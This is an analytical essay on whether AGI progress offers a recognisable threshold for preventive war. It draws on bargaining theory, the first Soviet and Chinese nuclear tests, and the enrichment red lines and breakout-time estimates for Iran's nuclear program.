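# Does AGI Have a Threshold Like a Nuclear Test? Red Lines, Observability and Preventive War

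## The argument that AGI offers no clear moment for war

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of cognitive tasks. There is no agreed test for it. Companies in the United States and China are trying to build it, and some scholars of international relations think the first country to succeed could gain a large and perhaps permanent advantage. The advantage would be greatest if AGI led quickly to superintelligence, AI that far exceeds people in nearly every cognitive domain. States have fought over such prospects before. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, note that fear of a rival's decisive advantage has driven states to preventive war, a war that a state begins now because it expects its rival to be stronger later. (Preemptive war is something else: an answer to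 an attack that seems imminent.)

Some analysts, several of them at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, argue that a war to prevent AGI is unlikely partly because nobody would know when to start it. The usual comparison is with nuclear weapons programs. A government that wanted to stop a rival's bomb could watch for a certain level of uranium enrichment, a weapon test or a deployed missile. Each of these is a threshold, a point that observers can in principle distinguish from what came before. A threshold becomes a red line when a state announces or hints that it will punish a rival for crossing it. These analysts hold that progress toward AGI has no threshold that leaders could use in this way.

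### Why a state would fight over power its rival does not yet have

The standard explanation of preventive war comes from the political scientist James Fearon's "Rationalist Explanations for War" (1995). War destroys things that both sides value, so some settlement should always leave both better off than fighting. Fearon asked why states fight anyway, and one of his answers is that a state may be unable to commit itself to the settlement. A rising state would willingly promise not to exploit its future strength, but no higher authority can enforce that promise, and once the state is strong it will have reason to demand more.

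Suppose two states dispute something worth 100, and a war would cost each of them 10. The declining state has a 60 per cent chance of winning today, so war is worth 50 to it (60 minus 10). Both sides would do better with any settlement that gives it between 50 and 70 than with war. But next year its chance of winning will fall to 20 per cent, and war will be worth only 10 to it. The rival can then reopen the settlement and offer little more than 10. The declining state therefore has to weigh a war worth 50 now against a peace that may soon be worth about 10.

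Robert Powell, in "War as a Commitment Problem" (2006), showed that the size and speed of the shift in power matter most. Roughly, bargaining breaks down when the declining state loses more in one step than the two sides together save by not fighting. In the example, it loses 40 at once, while peace saves 20. If it had lost the same 40 at 5 a year, its rival could have kept the peace with modest concessions along the way.

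Powell's result implies that if AI shifts power slowly, the motive for preventive war weakens, even when everyone can measure the shift perfectly. Neither Fearon's model nor Powell's includes a triggering event. In both, the declining state attacks because of the shift it expects, which it can anticipate without a nuclear test. The idea that war requires a recognisable moment therefore needs a basis outside these models.

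### Focal points

The argument draws largely on the work of the economist Thomas Schelling. For *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Schelling asked people where and when they would go to meet someone in New York if the two of them could not communicate beforehand. A majority chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. Each person picked the booth because the other would probably think of it too, not because it was an especially good place to meet. Schelling called such an outcome a focal point, meaning one that people expect each other to choose because it stands out, even without an agreement.

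Schelling used the idea to explain how enemies keep a war limited without negotiating. In Korea the United States did not use nuclear weapons or bomb China, and China left American bases in Japan alone. The limits that held were mostly differences of kind. Schelling's best-known illustration is poison gas. Both sides can guess a rule of "no gas", but a rule allowing a little gas, or gas against soldiers only, is one of dozens of possible rules, and neither side can be sure which one the other has in mind. Points on a scale have the same weakness. Each looks much like its neighbours, so a side that gives way at one point has no obvious reason to hold at the next. The line between nuclear and conventional weapons has held because everybody can tell which side of it a weapon falls on, even though the smallest nuclear weapon might do no more damage than a large conventional raid.

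A preventive war poses similar coordination problems. Ministers who agree that a rival is becoming dangerous still have to agree on when to attack. Allies have to accept the timing if the attacker needs their bases or votes. The rival has to know which step will bring an attack, or the threat cannot deter it from taking that step. If the rival's capabilities are growing smoothly, a leader who proposes to strike at one point will face colleagues who prefer a later one, and waiting another month will nearly always seem to add little risk.

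### The premises and the people who argue them

Laid out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. Leaders need a recognisable occasion to choose preventive war, to persuade allies and to make their earlier threats believable.
2. Nuclear programs supplied such occasions.
3. AI progress is gradual, uneven and partly hidden, and supplies none.
4. This route to war is therefore weaker for AGI than it was for nuclear weapons.

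Several authors have contributed parts of this argument, and they do not all draw the same conclusion from them. An early version appears in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a commentary by Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr that RAND published in March 2025. They were criticising Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a proposal that states deter a bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage the rival's project. Mazarr took the criticism further in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (2026), where he summarised their objection as "there's no obvious threshold at which to launch an attack". He also repeated their original worry that neither government could easily tell when the other's program had reached "the critical moment of danger".

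The three still feared a "hair-trigger balance", with each government watching the other's laboratories in a state close to paranoia. The lack of a clear threshold can therefore raise or lower the risk of war. It makes mistakes more likely if states have made a standing threat to attack, but otherwise leaves them without an occasion to do so. Premise 4 fits the situation without a standing threat much better. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, regards the ambiguity itself as the main danger.

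Mazarr gives the fullest case for the third premise, and most of it concerns the nature of the technology. He expects superintelligence to come unevenly, from "a thousand incremental steps" over a longer period than its advocates suggest. He thinks biology, scientific discovery and strategic decision-making are too complex for great intelligence to produce proportionate results. Where AI does bring real gains, people will still need years to validate the discoveries and manufacture the goods. Developers will also probably need methods beyond today's language models, which would make the path longer and more varied. If he is right, no single moment would let one country impose itself on the rest. He also judges the mood in Washington and Beijing to be calm, since American officials assume they are ahead and most reports suggest that Chinese experts see a gradual competition in which spreading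 AI through the economy matters as much as having the best model.

The argument rests on forecasts, and its most contested part is the forecast that progress will be gradual. Rendall and colleagues take seriously the possibility of an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then do the same faster. Writing in October 2026, they thought the early stages were arguably already visible in the work that AI coding agents do for AI engineers. In Powell's terms, an explosion would be the dangerous case, a large shift in one step. Mazarr himself grants much of this, writing that the picture could change if "a single, profound threshold emerged", or if leaders came to believe in a sudden and decisive advantage that did not exist.

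RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025) criticizes American national security circles for picturing a sprint to a clear finish line, the first discrete AGI. It argues that they should instead prepare for a marathon of adoption. But a minister who believes in the finish line may also believe that a rival is about to cross it.

Other writers put more weight on what outsiders can see. Rehman, in the Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*, lists "threshold observability" among the first limits of the nuclear analogy. American and British aircraft used paper filters to collect radioactive dust from the first Soviet test, and Rehman doubts that any equivalent will exist for the first superintelligence. Neither side's intelligence services are likely to know when a cycle of self-improvement has properly begun. Even the country that built the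 system might recognise it only gradually. Rehman cites the Soviet Sputnik satellite of 1957 and Western surprise at the Chinese company DeepSeek's low-cost models as evidence that governments misjudge a rival's progress.

In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, Kreps likewise argues that AI has no missile counts or deployments to watch, because the progress that matters is in datasets, proprietary code and private computing clusters. Erin Dumbacher, a nuclear security specialist, draws a similar conclusion from the history of arms control in *The Path of Most Resistance* (2025). Dumbacher writes that treaties have relied on tests, quantities or uses that the other side could observe, and that AGI, as an information technology, is unlikely to offer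 them.

Mazarr's and Rehman's reasons have different consequences. If progress is gradual, there is no decisive moment for even the best spies to find. If a decisive moment exists but is hidden, a defector or an intercepted message could reveal it overnight, giving the rival's government an occasion for war and very little time to think. Secrecy is therefore a much weaker guarantee of peace than gradual progress.

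In "AGI is not a milestone" (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that no particular level of AI capability has special significance, so there is no arrival of AGI to observe. They contrast AGI with the goal of the Manhattan Project, the American wartime program that built the atomic bomb. That goal made sense as a milestone, they argue, because nobody can doubt an explosion and because the weapon had immediate effects. The economic effects of an AI system depend on how fast people and institutions put it to use. Even with a perfect test for AGI, a foreign government would therefore learn little about the current balance of power when a system passed it. Just Security's *Rethinking the Global AI Race* (2025) similarly describes AI as "not a discrete project with a clear endpoint", unlike building a nuclear weapon. Mitre and Predd, two organisers of RAND's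 work on the subject, leave the matter open in *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, where they write of an "unknown, potentially unknowable threshold".

These authors say far less about the second premise, that nuclear programs did supply clear occasions for war, and it may rest on a confusion between launching a nuclear weapon and developing one. Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* explains nuclear deterrence by its clear red line and by the visibility of an incoming strike. That red line is the launch of a weapon. A state that wants to prevent a rival from getting the bomb needs a line years earlier, in a program that, like AGI development, advances gradually and in secret.

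The first premise also has a gap, because Schelling's reasoning applies to people who must coordinate with one another. A government that can act alone, through a cyberattack or covert sabotage, has fewer people to persuade and can rely on its own estimate of the danger. A recognisable occasion should therefore matter more for open war fought alongside allies than for secret operations.

### Other reasons to expect no war

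Analysts who think preventive war is improbable have reasons beyond the missing threshold. The most direct study is *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash 2025), a working paper that RAND later issued as *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. Burdette and Demelash examined three scenarios in which pressure for preventive action might lead to an attack, and judged the probability of war "low in absolute terms".

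Four variables drive their estimate, as quoted in the newsletter Import AI: the character of the expected shift in power, the effectiveness of the available preventive strategies, the costs of those strategies, and how inevitable conflict with the rival seems. A visible trigger is not among them and could matter only indirectly, for example by making leaders surer that a shift is coming. On this account, the odds of attack are highest when leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting benefit from being first. Leaders can hold these beliefs about what AGI will do without knowing when it will arrive.

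One of Burdette and Demelash's findings is hard to reconcile with the threshold argument. They think an attack is more likely when a state is trying to preserve a monopoly on AGI than when it is trying to prevent one. An attacker that already has AGI would presumably know what the last steps involve, which companies and machines they require, and what signs to look for in a rival. Uncertainty about a rival's progress would therefore protect the follower less than it protects the leader.

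Rendall and colleagues give other reasons to doubt that a state would launch a preventive attack. Superintelligence is still a theoretical possibility, and policymakers may dismiss it as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not destroy a rival's program. Strikes on data centres might, but the leading AI powers are the United States and China, both with nuclear weapons, and Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either going to war over a rival's "ostensibly harmless activity". They make one exception: a state might risk even nuclear war if it were evident that the other side's leading systems were undergoing an intelligence explosion. That would be a threshold for war, but only if the rival could see it being crossed. *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, from Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that the first state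 with AGI would gain less than people suppose, because great-power war is so competitive and decisive victory so hard to achieve. Leaders who shared that view would have little reason to attack preventively, whether or not AGI had a clear threshold.

### Can people make a threshold?

Schelling's theory also contains the best reply to the argument. A mediator's suggestion, a precedent or a public announcement can become a focal point, just as a physical event can, provided each side expects the other to treat it as special. A limit set by a treaty stands out from nearby numbers because exceeding it is a breach. Some uranium enrichment levels, for example, have acquired political meaning even though they are points on a continuous scale. For AI, the focal point might be a company's declaration that it has built AGI, a definition in a contract, or an agreed limit on computing power or on a test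 score.

Governments and companies can also make AI progress more visible. In a chapter of Kreps and colleagues, Kreps assumes that rivals could follow one another's progress without inspecting code, through published evaluations, disclosures about models and the footprint of large computing facilities. States may not want that much openness, since a state that discloses while its rival conceals may put itself at a disadvantage.

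Nor will any announcement do. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, lists seven conditions for deterrence, three of them about the red line. A rival must be unable to take the unwanted action without crossing the line, the deterring state must be able to monitor it, and it must be possible to communicate the line clearly. Those conditions, together with the points that Schelling and the other authors raise, yield five questions to ask of any proposed threshold, nuclear or AI:

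1. Can outsiders see it?
2. Do rivals agree what it is?
3. Does it come early enough to act on?
4. Does it track the danger?
5. Is it hard to evade?

An AGI threshold would be hard to observe, agree on, match to the danger and enforce. MIRI notes that developers often cannot predict what their next model will be able to do. A system's abilities can also grow considerably after its main training, so a foreign government would have to track changing capabilities from a distance. Rivals who use the word AGI in different senses will not agree on whether anyone has reached it. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), argues that the danger depends on the gap between countries. Reaching superintelligence a week before China would not by itself make the United States supreme, but a threshold that records only who arrived first would not show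 how large the lead was. A state can also evade a threshold by advancing in steps so small that none clearly crosses it, a tactic strategists call salami slicing.

A line that does well on one of these questions may also do badly on another. One possible line is the point at which AI systems carry out AI research entirely by themselves. This is close to what people fear, so it does well on the fourth question. But it happens inside a company's computers, and a government that waited for it would be reacting, in the words of MIRI, "as late in the game as one could possibly react". MIRI would move the line back to the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centres. Those come earlier and are easier to see, but they are further from the danger. The same chips serve ordinary business, so a state that enforced such a line would be threatening force over equipment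 before anyone knew how it would be used. MIRI accepts that the drawbacks would include delaying some of the benefits of AI.

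## The first Soviet and Chinese nuclear tests, 1949 and 1964

A first weapon test is the event in a nuclear program closest to the kind of line Schelling described. It either happens or it does not, and other countries' instruments can detect it even if the testing state wants to hide it. If clear thresholds make preventive war easier to choose, first tests are a good place to look for evidence. Two hostile governments reached this point while the United States held a large nuclear lead, the Soviet Union on 29 August 1949 and China on 16 October 1964. American officials had been considering an attack on China for almost two years by the time it tested, and their declassified papers show that the test itself counted for little in their decision.

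### Reading the dust of August 1949

The Soviet government exploded its first bomb in Kazakhstan in 1949 without announcing it. According to History News Network, it did not know that the United States could detect a distant nuclear blast. On 3 September, an American weather plane flying from Japan to Alaska collected dust on a paper filter. Technicians measured 85 radioactive counts a minute, above the 50 needed to raise an alert. This was weak evidence of a bomb, because analysts had attributed all 111 earlier alerts to natural causes. More flights followed the air mass. On 9 September, the director of the CIA, Admiral Roscoe Hillenkoetter, could tell President Truman only of "an abnormal radio-active contamination" over the North Pacific, in a report later highlighted by Foreign Policy.

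Chemists then had to work out what had made the dust radioactive, and when. Splitting uranium or plutonium atoms produces a mixture of isotopes in known proportions, which decay at different rates. Molybdenum-99 has a half-life of 2.75 days, and barium-140 has a half-life of 12.8 days. Eleven days after an explosion, one sixteenth of the molybdenum remains but more than half of the barium, so the ratio of molybdenum to barium has fallen to about a ninth of its starting value. Chemists could use this ratio to calculate the day the atoms formed. If several isotopes all give the same day, the source was almost certainly an explosion, because a reactor makes these isotopes over months and an accident would release a mixture of ages. The Air Force's analysts dated the event to between 26 and 29 August.

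The Air Force asked a panel of outside scientists to check the evidence. Vannevar Bush, who had directed American military research during the war, led the panel, and its members included Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime head of the Los Alamos laboratory. They met on 19 September and agreed that the evidence pointed to a bomb. Burr (2009), a historian at the National Security Archive, documents that the finding took the combined work of the Air Force, the Atomic Energy Commission and scientific intelligence.

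Truman was the one man who could have ordered a war over the Soviet test, and he did not fully believe the Soviets had a bomb, although the physical evidence was about as good as such evidence gets. On 23 September he told the public that "an atomic explosion occurred in the U.S.S.R.", without calling it a bomb (Truman (1949), *Statement by President Truman in Response to First Soviet Nuclear Test*). In January 1953, just after leaving office and after two more Soviet tests, he told a reporter that he was still not convinced the Russians had a working bomb.

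The United States was worse at forecasting the Soviet bomb than at detecting the test. On 20 September, the day after Bush's panel met and three weeks after the test, the CIA issued an estimate that the Soviet Union might have a bomb by mid-1950 at the earliest and most probably by mid-1953. A president who had planned to strike shortly before the Soviet Union got the bomb would have thought he had at least another nine months.

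Truman responded to the Soviet test by building more weapons. He ordered work on the hydrogen bomb in January 1950 and requested a policy review, NSC 68, which called for far higher military spending and rejected preventive war. Some military officers favored preventive war. In September 1950 the Air Force suspended Major General Orvil Anderson, commandant of its Air War College, after he told a newspaper that he could destroy the Soviet bomb sites in a week if ordered to.

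### What Kennedy's and Johnson's officials considered

American officials had expected a Chinese test since at least 1960, so it did not surprise them as the Soviet test had. An adviser recalled that President Kennedy thought it was likely to be "historically the most significant and worst event of the 1960s" (Burr and Richelson 2000). That paper, *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, is the fullest account of what the Kennedy and Johnson administrations considered doing about China's nuclear program.

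In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff sent the Pentagon's civilian leaders a list of ways to put pressure on China. The options ranged from diplomacy and propaganda, through sabotage, a naval blockade and a South Korean invasion of North Korea, to conventional air raids on China's nuclear plants and the use of a tactical nuclear weapon. General Curtis LeMay, a well-known hawk, forwarded the list with the comment that overt force was "unrealistic". He warned that China might retaliate, that an attack would be hard to justify abroad, and that China could later break a test ban it had been forced to sign. He thought the chances of success would improve if the Soviet Union took part or at least approved.

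Kennedy had already considered attacking China's nuclear facilities. William Foster, his arms control director, recalled him wondering aloud whether "an anonymous airplank" might take them out, or whether the Russians might do it. Unredacted's *The Possibility of an Accidental Drop on Chinese Nuclear Facilities* (2014) treats Foster's recollection as further evidence that senior officials were interested in arranging an "accidental" bombing with Moscow. In July 1963 Kennedy had his envoy Averell Harriman ask Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev whether he would act against the Chinese program or accept American action. Khrushchev would not discuss it and said a China with the bomb would become "more restrained".

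The Nationalist government on Taiwan was more willing. That September Chiang Ching-kuo, the president's son, proposed dropping commandos on the nuclear sites. Kennedy asked whether planes carrying 300 to 500 men would be shot down if they flew as far inland as Baotou, where the CIA believed China had a plutonium reactor. He did not want another Bay of Pigs, the failed landing in Cuba two years earlier. In the autumn a Nationalist pilot tried and failed to fly an infrared camera over Baotou to learn whether the reactor was running. A running reactor would have been off limits to attack, a consideration that later led Israel to bomb reactors before they started. By December the Joint Chiefs had a plan for a conventional air attack, but it needed so many sorties that they suggested considering nuclear weapons instead.

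These plans included little about what a Chinese bomb would change. Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, concluded in October 1963 that it would not "alter the real relations of power among the major states". He thought Chinese leaders would probably stay cautious, because the United States could devastate China and China could not reach the United States. In a study of military action finished in April 1964, he found that a strike would delay China's program by perhaps four or five years. It might miss undiscovered plants, and China would probably rebuild underground and could retaliate against Taiwan or American bases. In Powell's terms, the coming shift in power was too small and too slow to be worth a war.

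Others in the government expected a much larger shift. At a planning lunch on 17 September 1964, Henry Rowen, a Pentagon official, argued that colleagues were looking only at the first few years. He pointed out that Soviet power had grown enormously in the fifteen years since the first Soviet test. He thought a limited conventional raid could destroy the two main Chinese installations and delay the programme by two to five years. Robert Johnson answered that China was far less advanced than the Soviet Union had been in 1949 and that one raid would not be enough. *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964 Part II* (Burr 2014) describes a paper from Rowen's office a few weeks later, which warned that by 1980 a serious conflict with China might mean 100 million American deaths. Walt Rostow, who headed the State Department's planning staff, thought nuclear weapons tended to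 make their owners more careful, and cited Soviet behaviour over Berlin. The two sides disagreed about the size of the shift and the cost of stopping it, the quantities in Fearon's and Powell's models, and were not waiting for a test to settle the matter.

### The decision to let the test happen

Satellite photographs from August 1964 showed a tower and instrument sites at Lop Nur, in China's far west, and a test seemed near. On 15 September, Secretary of State Dean Rusk, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara, CIA Director John McCone and National Security Adviser McGeorge Bundy agreed that it would be better to let China test than to launch an unprovoked attack alone. They would consider bombing the nuclear sites only if fighting with China broke out for some other reason. President Johnson approved this the same day.

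McCone's *Memorandum for the Record* (1964) describes a lunch discussion about whether to send a spy plane over Lop Nur to find out when China would test. Rusk did not much care about the date, because he considered the test inevitable and knew of no political action he would take if he knew it. McCone objected that the government could use the information to approach the Russians, consult allies or plant stories in the press. None of his suggestions was military. This is some evidence against the claim that nuclear programs gave leaders a usable moment for war. The test was the clearest threshold in the whole program, and Rusk, with some weeks' notice, saw no use for knowing when it would come.

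The officials did want an occasion to act, though, which gives some support to the idea that leaders need one. Bundy's note of the meeting, which the Los Angeles Times quotes in *U.S. Considered '64 Bombing to Keep China Nuclear-Free*, lists steps they might take with Moscow. One was for the two powers to give up underground testing themselves and then "hold the Chinese accountable if they test in any way". Such an agreement would have made a Chinese test a red line, a constructed focal point of the sort Schelling's theory allows. Rostow thought a broad test ban would create the best possible atmosphere for a strike. But when Bundy raised the subject with the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, on 25 September, Dobrynin made it clear that Moscow already took a Chinese bomb for granted. Robert Johnson had also seen in April that China would probably test before anyone could negotiate such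 a treaty.

Rostow also said that a Chinese attack in Southeast Asia would make an "overwhelming case" for bombing the nuclear plants. So these men were thinking of acting after a treaty breach or an act of aggression, which other governments would accept as a reason. A Chinese nuclear test in its own desert, which broke no promise China had made, did not qualify. They also thought it unwise to threaten China publicly beforehand. When Assistant Secretary of State William Bundy suggested on 4 September that Rusk hint at preventive action in a speech, Robert Johnson replied that the warning would help China defend the sites and give it a justification for the bomb.

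Johnson had other reasons not to attack China. He was running for election as the peace candidate, and he wanted to keep China out of the war in Vietnam. Burr and Richelson think the election probably mattered but do not call it decisive, since Johnson did authorize the approach to Dobrynin.

Having decided not to stop the test, the administration used its advance knowledge to persuade other governments that crossing the nuclear threshold did not matter much. Allen Whiting, a China specialist at the State Department, indirectly leaked word of the test to CBS News. On 29 September a spokesman read out a statement, approved by Rusk, that an explosion "might occur in the near future", and added that China was a long way from being able to deliver a bomb. Three weeks later, according to the State Department's *Memorandum for the Record* (1964), Rusk told congressional leaders that several ambassadors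 had found the warning very useful in limiting the shock.

### Uranium, not plutonium

The same officials were badly wrong about the bomb itself. American analysts assumed that China would use plutonium, as the other nuclear powers had in their first tests. A simple bomb needs less plutonium than uranium, and enriching uranium is laborious. When spy planes photographed the complex at Baotou in 1963, analysts mistook it for a plutonium reactor because it resembled a French one. They also knew of a uranium enrichment plant at Lanzhou but believed it had room for only about 1,800 of the 4,000 stages needed to make weapons-grade material. But Lanzhou produced its first satisfactory batch of weapons-grade uranium in mid-January 1964.

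Because of this mistake, the CIA misread good evidence. In its estimate of 26 August 1964, it said that Lop Nur could be ready in two months, but concluded that China would not test before the end of the year because it could not yet have enough plutonium. Whiting disagreed. According to Burr's *The United States, China, and the Bomb*, he doubted that China would have built a tower with no test in prospect, and he had read a report that Premier Zhou Enlai had told the president of Mali to expect a test in October. On 15 October, the day before China tested, the CIA dropped its earlier judgement and said it thought a test could come at any time and would come within six to eight months.

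Detection was easy this time. China announced the test, and eleven of the thirteen American stations able to pick up its electromagnetic pulse did so. Aircraft based in Japan collected debris on more than thirty flights. Yet on 17 October McCone still spoke of plutonium to the National Security Council, and said he did not expect the Lanzhou plant to operate for two or three years. Two days later Glenn Seaborg, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, told congressional leaders that the bomb had probably used plutonium. Evidence from the debris contradicted him that same day, and on 20 October he told the cabinet that, to the commission's surprise, the bomb had contained uranium-235. In December a spy plane's infrared sensors confirmed that the Lanzhou plant was running.

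This matters for the other nuclear red lines too. If the United States had announced in 1963 that it would attack once China produced weapons-grade uranium, China would have crossed the line in January 1964, and Washington would have found out from the test's fallout nine months later. The mistake could also have ruined a raid. Robert Johnson had thought a Nationalist sabotage team might be able to destroy Baotou, and according to his information, the Lanzhou plant was unfinished and perhaps impossible to finish. A team sent only to Baotou would have left the Lanzhou enrichment plant intact.

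### Was it too late?

A successful test shows that a country can build a working bomb, and no air raid can destroy that knowledge. The test therefore comes too late for a government that wants to keep its rival from getting the bomb at all, but not for one that wants to keep the rival from building an arsenal. In late 1949 the Soviet Union had at most a bomb or two, while the United States had well over a hundred. In 1964 China's main bomber had a range of about 600 nautical miles, and CIA director John McCone said that until analysts had examined the test debris, he could not judge whether China could make a bomb small enough to fit inside it. He expected many years to pass before China had a sophisticated means of delivery, even against its neighbours.

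After China's 1964 test, Chiang Kai-shek, who thought Taiwan would be the first target, demanded strikes on the mainland's nuclear plants before China could deliver its weapons. In December 1964 George Rathjens, an American arms control official, argued that Robert Johnson had underestimated the benefits of an attack, which might discourage other countries from building nuclear weapons. A presidential committee on nuclear proliferation considered an attack but left the idea out of its January 1965 report.

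The test had made an attack less attractive in two ways. An attack would achieve less, since China would know how to start again. It would also be more dangerous, because any uranium that survived could end up in a bomb of proven design, and for some weeks American officials did not know where the uranium had come from. The nearest thing to a later threat came in August 1969, almost five years after the test, when fighting on the Sino-Soviet border led the Soviet Union to threaten China's nuclear facilities. The Soviets sounded out Washington, which was no longer interested. Burr and Richelson leave open whether the threat was serious.

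No state has answered a rival's first nuclear test with a preventive attack. The Soviet Union did not attack Britain after its test in 1952 or France in 1960, and Pakistan did not attack India in 1974. The most plausible exception is the fighting between India and Pakistan at Kargil in 1999, a year after Pakistan's first tests, but Pakistan started it by sending forces across the line dividing Kashmir, and neither side was trying to destroy the other's nuclear program. No one attacked over the ambiguous flash that an American satellite recorded in 1979, either. Only seven countries are known to have tested after the United States, and most of them were protected by a powerful ally or their own army. The record is therefore not evidence that tests make war less likely, but it does show that a threshold can be about as clear as physics allows without anyone going to war over it.

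North Korea's test of 9 October 2006 should have been the best case for an attack. The government had announced the test six days earlier, and the American diplomat Christopher Hill had replied that the United States was "not going to live with a nuclear North Korea". The test partly failed. North Korea had told China to expect about four kilotons, but the yield was less than one, compared with roughly 22 for the first Soviet and Chinese bombs. Seismometers recorded a shock so small that, on that evidence alone, it could have come from a very large pile of conventional explosives. A week after the test, American intelligence confirmed from air samples collected on 11 October that the explosion was nuclear.

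The timing could hardly have been better for an attack, because North Korea had shown that it wanted the bomb and had the material, but not that its design worked properly. But it had already separated enough plutonium for several weapons, which outsiders could not reliably locate, and its artillery could reach Seoul. The Security Council imposed sanctions, but the red line had moved from possessing nuclear weapons to transferring them. President George W. Bush called the test a provocation and warned that the United States would hold North Korea fully accountable if it passed nuclear weapons or material to other states or to terrorists.

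## Iran's enrichment program: red lines, breakout time and the attacks of 2025 and 2026

A government that wants to stop a rival before its first nuclear test has to draw its red line earlier. For Iran, most of the proposed lines have concerned uranium enrichment, the process that turns natural uranium into reactor fuel or bomb material. Enrichment can be measured, and for years inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, tracked Iran's stock of enriched uranium to a tenth of a kilogram. This should make Iran a favourable case for the argument that nuclear programs give leaders a recognisable moment for war. Most such cases do not end in force, but Israel and the United States attacked Iran in June 2025 and again from 28 February 2026. They did not justify the attacks in either year by saying that Iran had just crossed a declared enrichment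 level.

### What the percentages mean

About 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that can sustain a chain reaction. Almost all the rest is uranium-238. The enrichment level is the share of uranium-235. Most power reactors run on uranium at 3 to 5 per cent, some research reactors use 20 per cent, and bombs usually contain about 90 per cent. The IAEA (2026) classes uranium enriched to 20 per cent or more as highly enriched. Iran enriches by spinning uranium gas in centrifuges, which push the heavier molecules outwards and leave the gas near the centre slightly richer in uranium-235. A single centrifuge achieves little, so engineers connect many in cascades.

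Enrichment percentages are a poor guide to how much work remains. Of every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, about 7 are uranium-235 and 993 are uranium-238. If no uranium-235 is lost, reaching 5 per cent means removing 860 of the uranium-238 atoms. Removing another 105 gives 20 per cent, 23 more gives 60 per cent, and just 4 more gives 90 per cent.

Engineers measure the effort in separative work units (SWU). Suppose a plant turns a mass F of feed into a mass P of product and a mass W of waste, and the fractions of uranium-235 in them are f, p and w. The work is

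S = P·V(p) + W·V(w) − F·V(f), where V(x) = (2x − 1) · ln[x / (1 − x)].

V is zero for an even mixture of the two isotopes and grows as the mixture becomes purer in either one. The plant neither creates nor destroys uranium-235, so F = P(p − w) / (f − w), and W = F − P.

For the product, the usual yardstick is the IAEA's "significant quantity", 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. This is roughly the amount with which the agency can no longer rule out that someone could make a bomb, allowing for losses on the way. At 90 per cent enrichment it comes to 27.8 kg of uranium. If the waste still contains 0.3 per cent uranium-235, the formula gives these results for one bomb's worth:

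| Starting material | Uranium needed | Work left | Share of work already done | Time at 4,500 SWU a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural (0.71%) | 6,060 kg | 5,360 SWU | none | 14 months |
| 3.67% | 740 kg | 1,920 SWU | 64% | 5 months |
| 5% | 530 kg | 1,540 SWU | 71% | 4 months |
| 20% | 127 kg | 510 SWU | 90% | 6 weeks |
| 60% | 42 kg | 130 SWU | 98% | 10 days |

The exact shares depend on the waste. A plant in a hurry would leave more uranium-235 behind, use up more feed and finish sooner.

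The last column is the breakout time, the time a state would need to produce enough weapons-grade material for one bomb. Building the bomb takes longer. Nobody can observe a breakout time, so analysts calculate it from the stock of enriched uranium, the number and quality of the centrifuges, and an assumption about how much material a bomb needs. *Blocking the Breakout* (Noronha 2024), a paper for the Washington think tank JINSA, puts that amount at about 16 kg of uranium enriched to 90 per cent, a little over half the IAEA's figure. Two governments with identical inspection reports could therefore disagree about whether Iran had reached a given breakout time.

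### Netanyahu's line and Obama's

In September 2012 the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, held up a cartoon of a bomb at the UN General Assembly and drew a red line across its neck. The cartoon put Iran 70 per cent of the way to bomb material once it finished low enrichment, and 90 per cent once it finished medium enrichment. These figures match the shares of work in the table for 5 and 20 per cent uranium, and are not enrichment levels. Netanyahu set his red line at the end of the medium stage, demanding that Iran not accumulate enough uranium at about 20 per cent to make one bomb if enriched further.

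A few weeks later, Michael Singh of the Washington Institute, a think tank on Middle East policy, explained the worry behind the line in *Defining Our Red Lines* (Singh, 2012). He wrote that a growing stock might shorten the breakout time until nobody could mount a military response before Iran had made a bomb's worth of material and hidden it. Singh also saw that Iran could control how close it came to the line. It could approach it faster by running more centrifuges, or retreat by turning its uranium gas enriched to 20 per cent into fuel plates for a research reactor in Tehran, a form unsuitable for further enrichment.

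Iran did this. By November 2013, according to the IAEA, it had made about 410 kg of gas enriched to 20 per cent, but slightly less than 200 kg remained in gas form. Analysts generally thought a bomb would take about 240 kg of the gas. The gas is about two-thirds uranium by weight, so Iran had about 130 kg of uranium in this form, slightly more than the 127 kg in the table. Whether Iran had stayed below the line therefore depended on how efficient one assumed its plants would be, because that assumption affected how much uranium a bomb would take.

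This is probably the best evidence that an enrichment line can deter. Netanyahu named a limit, and Iran carefully stayed under what most people took it to be. But Iran had other reasons for restraint, including sanctions and, from mid-2013, a president, Hassan Rouhani, who wanted an agreement. Iran also kept expanding its program. According to the political scientist Lebovic (2016), in *Red Lines and Green Lights*, it went from a couple of hundred centrifuges to almost 20,000 in the dozen years before the interim deal of late 2013. Lebovic argued that adding to the 20 per cent stock was no more threatening than adding machines that made low-enriched uranium, since those machines could eventually supply a large arsenal.

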